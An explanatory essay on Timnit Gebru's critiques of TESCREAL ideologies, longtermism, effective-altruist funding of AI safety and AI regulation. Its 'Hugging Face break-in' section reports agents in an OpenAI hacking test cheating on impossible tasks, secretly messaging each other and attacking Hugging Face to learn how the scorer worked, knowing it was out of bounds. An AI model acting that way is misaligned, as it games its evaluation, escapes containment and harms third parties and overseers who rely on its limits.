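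| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics | The word dates from 2017 |

According to Gebru and Torres, the seven ideologies share four features. One is their common origins and overlapping membership, which are well documented. The biologist Julian Huxley wrote in a 1957 essay that the human species could "transcend itself" by controlling heredity, among other means. Two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society.

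Goertzel popularised the term "AGI" through the 2007 book he edited with Pennachin. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had suggested the term to him. IBM gives the same account in its history of the term. Goertzel's stated aim was "transhuman AGI", and in 2010 he published "A Cosmist Manifesto". Gebru said at the Truthdig event that she had expected a subtle link to eugenics and was surprised to find a direct one.

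The second common feature is a vision of both utopia and apocalypse. David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom in 1998, looked forward to "paradise engineering throughout the universe". Bostrom's 2014 book "Superintelligence" described doom as the default outcome of an AGI with the wrong aims, but still favoured building one with the right aims. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised "unlimited intelligence and energy" within the decade, while the company has warned of human extinction. Gebru calls this a secular religion. But a powerful technology might turn out very well or very badly, and people can believe this for reasons that aren't religious.

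Discriminatory attitudes are the third feature, and the most damaging charge. Torres found messages from 1996 on the Extropians' mailing list in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom, who wrote one of them, apologised for it in 2023. Other members worried that the press would call the movement "neo-eugenics, racist, neo-nazi". Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring system that deducted points from candidates with an IQ of 100 and added points only for IQs above 120. Gebru and Torres also point to favourable citations of Charles Murray, co-author of "The Bell Curve", a 1994 book that discussed racial differences in IQ.

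The fourth is the influence of rich backers. Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to the Singularity Institute, founded by the rationalist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and helped fund DeepMind, as did Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn. Of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in about its first year, $500 million (71%) came from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies. Other connections are much weaker. For example, Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant under Musk's xAI, although the money went to a separate nonprofit whose director advises xAI.

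### Does the label describe a creed?

Ozy Brennan grants in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the label can be useful. The essay appeared in Asterisk, a magazine with close ties to effective altruism. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cause deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else, and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look remarkably alike to a medieval peasant.

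Brennan objects that Torres attributes the assumptions behind a conversation to everyone taking part in it. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other galaxies. This is correct, and Gebru has said something similar. She told the Truthdig audience that the "REAL" part of the acronym, meaning rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, "does not have to be transhumanist", although longtermists seemed very like transhumanists to her. She suggested that the common thread was maximising some kind of utility. Torres answered that a person can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or a longtermist without being a utilitarian.

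By Gebru and Torres's own account, it is hard to name a belief that all seven ideologies require. They have instead documented a social network. Gebru explained that they used one acronym because the people involved "all go to the same conferences" and join each other's movements. Such a network can have a lot of influence without shared beliefs, but belonging to it is poor evidence of what a particular member thinks about race.

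Most of Brennan's essay concerns Torres, who has written far more on the subject than Gebru and has called for technological innovation to slow down or stop. Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies who need machines to stay alive. The question doesn't apply to Gebru's engineering argument, because an incubator is clearly a scoped system.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh attacked the label from the left in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" (2023), written before the paper came out. Hughes is a sociologist who has long argued for a democratic, egalitarian transhumanism. He and Sennesh called TESCREAL a conspiracy theory that lumps together incompatible philosophies, and pointed out that the left has its own tradition of hoping technology will free people. That tradition makes it hard to treat transhumanism as inherently right-wing. But "conspiracy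 theory" is unfair to the paper, because most of its evidence is published writing and reported investments, and its argument doesn't depend on a secret plot.

Academics have continued to use the idea. Torres restates it in a reference-work entry, *TESCREAL*, which dates the movement to the early 1990s and its great influence in Silicon Valley to about 2015. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adds an argument from the theorist Sylvia Wynter that the humanity these utopias promise to liberate does not include Black and marginalised people. Because it builds on Gebru and Torres's genealogy, it shows their influence but does not independently confirm the genealogy. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also cites their work, but its case against AGI as a goal does not depend on the link to eugenics.

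### Did these ideas start the AGI race?

The claim that these ideas descend from eugenics is sound for transhumanism and for the term AGI. It is weaker for effective altruism, which began with a focus on global poverty, and for the ambition to build AGI, since the researchers who proposed the first AI workshop in 1955 already wanted machines capable of the most advanced human thought. An idea's origins also prove little about its merits. For example, Galton developed correlation and regression, which researchers now use to detect racial discrimination.

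Gebru and Torres's argument therefore depends on the old attitudes having survived, and the evidence shows that some people held them but not how many. Torres has described one early article in the project as a catalogue of the "more egregious and shocking instances", and such a selection can't show how common these attitudes were. Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* objects that a hostile researcher can find someone in any of these communities who has said "something despicable or frightening". Stronger evidence for continuity is the value these communities place on intelligence as a single quantity that some people have more of. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, had already traced the political history of that concept through eugenics and IQ testing without using the TESCREAL label.

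The paper's boldest claim is that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI. Gebru and Torres concede that many people working on AGI do not hold them, and that some have never heard of them. They argue instead that the ideologies motivate the people who set the goals of the work and fund it. This is persuasive for the founding of the companies, partly because an investor interested only in profit had easier ways to make money in 2010. Legg supplied the term AGI and then co-founded DeepMind, whose founders approached Thiel for money after a conference on the singularity.

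Money explains more of what has happened since. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, and Microsoft then reportedly invested $10 billion in OpenAI. Neither the users nor Microsoft's shareholders needed to have a view on the singularity. The website Keep the Future Human, which opposes building AGI, says AI was largely a matter of scientific curiosity until about five years ago and is now a race among some of the world's largest companies and even countries. DeepSeek, which also says it is pursuing AGI, grew out of a Chinese hedge fund rather than Thiel's circle, though it adopted a goal that Goertzel and Legg had named.

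Gebru sees ideology and profit as compatible. At the Truthdig event she said the ideology "aligns very well with large corporations", because its message to billionaires is that saving humanity matters more than how they treat their workers. She traced the present dangers of AI to old ideas, including colonisation and "maximizing profit". If she is right, the race to build AGI would continue even if every transhumanist in Silicon Valley changed their mind.

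## Her case against longtermism and extinction-risk work funded by effective altruists

Longtermists think that preventing human extinction matters far more than preventing almost any other disaster, because extinction would also keep future generations from existing. Gebru told Duran in November 2026 that Musk made a similar distinction when they met in 2015. When she asked him whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, he answered that it would not kill every single human, but AI could.

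Bostrom put numbers on the longtermist argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He assumed that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each of them lives for a century, the number of future lives is:

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

Suppose a project lowers the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. The expected number of lives it saves is the number at stake multiplied by that change:

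10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives

Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so by this reckoning the project does as much good as preventing every malaria death for more than 160 years, even though it will almost certainly have no effect.

Gebru and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" have called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores the harm AI does today. The sum shows why, since a wrong done to a few million living people barely registers in a total of 10¹⁶ lives. The calculation also needs a probability that nobody could measure, and it is doubtful even whether a given project would lower extinction risk or raise it. If a project intended to reduce the risk raised it by 10⁻⁸ instead, the same multiplication would give 100 million expected deaths.

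Most people who worry about AI don't need the longtermist argument, because they think the danger is large and could arrive within decades. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. About 8 billion people are alive, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million people in expectation, even without counting future generations.

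The 5% figure is only the median of many guesses. Gebru disputes it because she thinks today's chatbots understand nothing. But that is a disagreement about what AI will be able to do, and rejecting longtermism doesn't settle it.

### From the WIRED essay to the 2026 interviews

In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) accused the effective altruism movement of driving AI research and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems". WIRED published the essay on 30 November 2022, a few weeks after Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. She complained that writers were paying more attention to the movement's ties to him than to its influence on AI.

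The following March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed it (Goudarzi, 2023). The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", and the paper's four listed authors objected. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained of "fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege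 that some of us don't have". The four were a little hard on the letter, which also called for audits and for liability when AI causes harm.

Two months later, more than 350 people signed a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. By September, AI executives were warning of catastrophe week after week, and Gebru returned to the subject in interviews to answer them. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said the executives were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as "all-knowing,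 superpowerful, superintelligent". She told Duran that the warnings carry a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the good guys control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does.

In these interviews, Gebru combines several accusations, each of which could be true even if the others are false. She believes that wealthy donors have shaped AI safety research and that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. She also believes that talk of "rogue" models hides negligence and leads to regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the industry it is meant to control.

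### Who pays for AI safety research

Effective altruists and their allies helped launch the companies now racing to build AGI. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and gained a seat on its board. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who fears extinction from AI, led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021, which raised $124 million. Both companies promised to develop AI safely, and both now sell some of the most capable models. Gebru's complaint about a race therefore has some merit, although Microsoft's later investment in OpenAI was far larger than Open Philanthropy's grant.

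Donors also influence what researchers study. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical safety research on 21 topics, and researchers who need salaries will tend to work on those topics. The Musk Foundation was the largest listed donor to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, giving about $4.2 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. AI ethics research depends on donors too. DAIR began with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and other funders, which also have their own priorities.

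A foundation grant to any community meets the standard Gebru set for DAIR, because the money doesn't come from a technology company or the military. Tallinn is harder to classify, because he has invested in an AI company and also paid for research into AI risks.

Gebru mentioned Tallinn in October when The Paper asked her about outside evaluators. METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced models and studies whether their developers could lose control of them. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Gebru said their investigation was not a real audit and that experienced cybersecurity experts should do the job. She argued that effective altruists such as Tallinn fund METR, that the same investors fund the companies it evaluates, and that the people involved live together, share friends and marry one another.

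METR's published list of donors partly supports her claim. It includes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Tallinn's money, and a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which has close ties to effective altruism. It also includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute, which are not effective altruist organisations. METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes parallel work by METR and the research institute RAND, and METR's share of their $38 million joint award was about $17 million. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it accepts a lot of free access to their models.

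OpenAI's terms limited the investigation more obviously than METR's donors did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) took no payment for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but they used roughly $400,000 of free access to an OpenAI model over six days at the company. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from the report. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, which Gebru wants someone to audit.

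Some people who share METR's worries were unhappy about this too. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that US air crash investigators get, required by law after serious incidents if companies would not agree to it.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

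Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that AI companies are "saying 'look over here'" to draw attention away from environmental destruction and exploited workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). If she is right, we would expect people who hear more about extinction to care less about these harms.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested that prediction in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose an analysis to suit the results. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about immediate harms such as bias, and others about benefits. All then rated how worried they were about various risks.

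In the experiments, headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more to begin with. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which more public worry about one risk means less about another. But reading a few headlines is different from living through years of coverage, and participants did not have to allocate funding or draft laws.

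Governments have to choose which AI risks to prioritize, and their record is mixed. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said the institute would not focus on bias. That looks like the displacement Gebru fears, though the government gave crime and national security as the new priorities and did not mention a machine takeover. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, regulates AI used in hiring and policing and also requires the makers of the most powerful general models to assess large-scale risks.

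US Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI". Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, presented it as the latest stage of his "descent into doomerism". Sanders had published a report on AI and job losses only months earlier, so he seems to be concerned about both issues.

The effect on research money is harder to determine. A dollar spent on extinction risk is a loss to AI ethics only if the donor would otherwise have given it to AI ethics, and Tallinn probably would not have. The two fields are more likely to compete when a university department has one post to fill.

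Two people replied to Gebru's WIRED interview of 11 September 2026. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, says he left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons and still ranks the risk of extinction higher. His is only one case, but it shows that someone who fears extinction can still care about what AI companies are doing now. The journalist Kelsey Piper answered that AI able to improve itself would worsen the harms Gebru names. For instance, a government that uses AI to watch its citizens could watch them more closely with a better system. Piper's reply gives people who care mainly about surveillance or labour a reason to find out whether self-improving AI is coming, though it will not persuade anyone who doubts that it is.

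### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The instructions allowed only one way of solving each task, which did not work for an estimated 30 to 40% of them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. They went ahead even though their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as out of bounds.

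Gebru told The Paper that OpenAI had trained models to exploit weaknesses and that, when tested, the models did what they were trained to do. She thought proper isolation would have prevented that kind of internet access, and that people should ask why the testers had failed to control the environment. She has also asked whether a bridge can decide to collapse. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, took the same view in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, blaming the company for "sidelining very basic engineering practices".

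Others saw a warning about the models themselves. A 2026 Fortune piece argued that people had long expected something like this and that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent it. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it "a major warning shot".

These readings conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI failed to isolate the agents, and the agents broke rules that they had evidently understood. Gebru's phrase about training needs qualifying, because OpenAI had trained its agents to find vulnerabilities but had not asked them to attack another company. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had also trained them to collaborate in certain cases. AI safety researchers call it misalignment when training produces behaviour that the developer did not want and the instructions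 ruled out. If Gebru's account of the cause is correct, it describes the problem these researchers work on.

The practical disagreement is about the remedy. Better isolation would have stopped this attack, as Gebru says, but it doesn't work for an agent whose job requires the internet, such as one that books travel or maintains a customer's website. The company then has to rely partly on the agent keeping to its limits, which several hundred of OpenAI's agents failed to do.

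Gebru's question about the bridge is a better guide to who is to blame. The comparison leaves out what was new about the break-in, because a bridge can't look for a way around its instructions. But a dog can ignore a command, and its owner may still have to pay for the bite. A company that knows its agents may break the rules has more reason to contain them. Gebru worries that a company whose chatbot says something dangerous to a child will blame the chatbot, and the same principle would rule out that excuse.

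KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the state's new law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the attack. California sued the company anyway on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). METR had already urged companies to log such incidents and open the worst of them to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This request is at odds with Gebru's accusation that people like those at METR help companies avoid accountability.

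### Voluntary standards and binding rules

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and a group of technology executives signed voluntary safety standards for AI at the White House. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, names Musk, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google among those who joined him. Gebru called the event a performance. She said that the United States already had ways to hold companies responsible and that Trump had given them the privilege of regulating themselves. Her charge of capture is most convincing here, because executives had spent weeks warning that their products might kill everyone and then signed standards they could legally ignore.

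Amodei has since asked for much more, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. He also wanted the government to be able to block risky training, and labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A company that wanted only to police itself would be unlikely to ask for a regulator that could stop its work.

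Binding rules can still favour the companies that ask for them, if smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture for this reason, and a reporter interviewed in a programme carried by TPT said the accusation is often heard from people like Sacks. He thinks Anthropic wants too much regulation. Gebru thinks the industry wants too little, but a single law could justify both complaints if it imposed expensive tests on newcomers and shielded established companies from lawsuits.

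In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already there, and it would have overridden some state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026). Anthropic said the wording on state laws was imprecise and promised to rewrite it. The clause on state laws is better evidence for Gebru's suspicion than any executive's remarks about extinction.

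Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied how AI companies and governments distort regulation, and found that influence over public debate was one of the two most common kinds of mechanism. This supports Gebru's view that stories matter. But the stories they found most often were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that the national interest requires a light touch. Extinction was not among these three, although warnings about powerful AI can support the national-interest argument. Gebru told The Paper that the message of these warnings to a government is that it would not want its rivals to have such models.

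Many of those who warn about extinction also have nothing to gain from regulatory capture. David Krueger, an academic at the University of Montreal, called in Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* for regulation and moratoriums. He wants governments to bring the development of superintelligence to "a grinding halt", which no AI company is lobbying for.

Gebru supports allowing enough time for proper testing, but she is wary even of a slowdown. She told The Paper that the phrase "slowing AI" assumes that AI can develop in only one direction and that companies are merely moving too fast. A 90-day wait between giant models would not stop companies from building them.

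### Work that joins AI ethics and AI safety

AI ethics and AI safety researchers do mostly work separately. In *Mind the Gap!*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship on 6,442 papers from twelve major AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other, and about 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between them. Much of this contact could therefore be lost if a few people changed jobs.

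AI ethics and AI safety researchers overlap more in what they study than in which events they attend. Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers for *AI Safety for Everyone* and found much work on practical faults in existing systems, such as software that fails when its inputs change slightly. They argued that treating AI safety as a synonym for preventing extinction excludes researchers who work on the same faults for other reasons. Gebru's datasheets and her insistence on testing a system for its intended use would fit well within their view of AI safety.

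Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) connects present harms to existential risk. It contrasts a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine with an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption weaken institutions until society collapses under a shock it could otherwise have survived. If this is a realistic danger, reducing today's harms also reduces existential risk, and a funder worried about extinction has a reason to pay for some of the work Gebru wants. Gebru would still object to justifying that work by its effect on existential risk, since in her view the harm a system does to people is reason enough to fix it.
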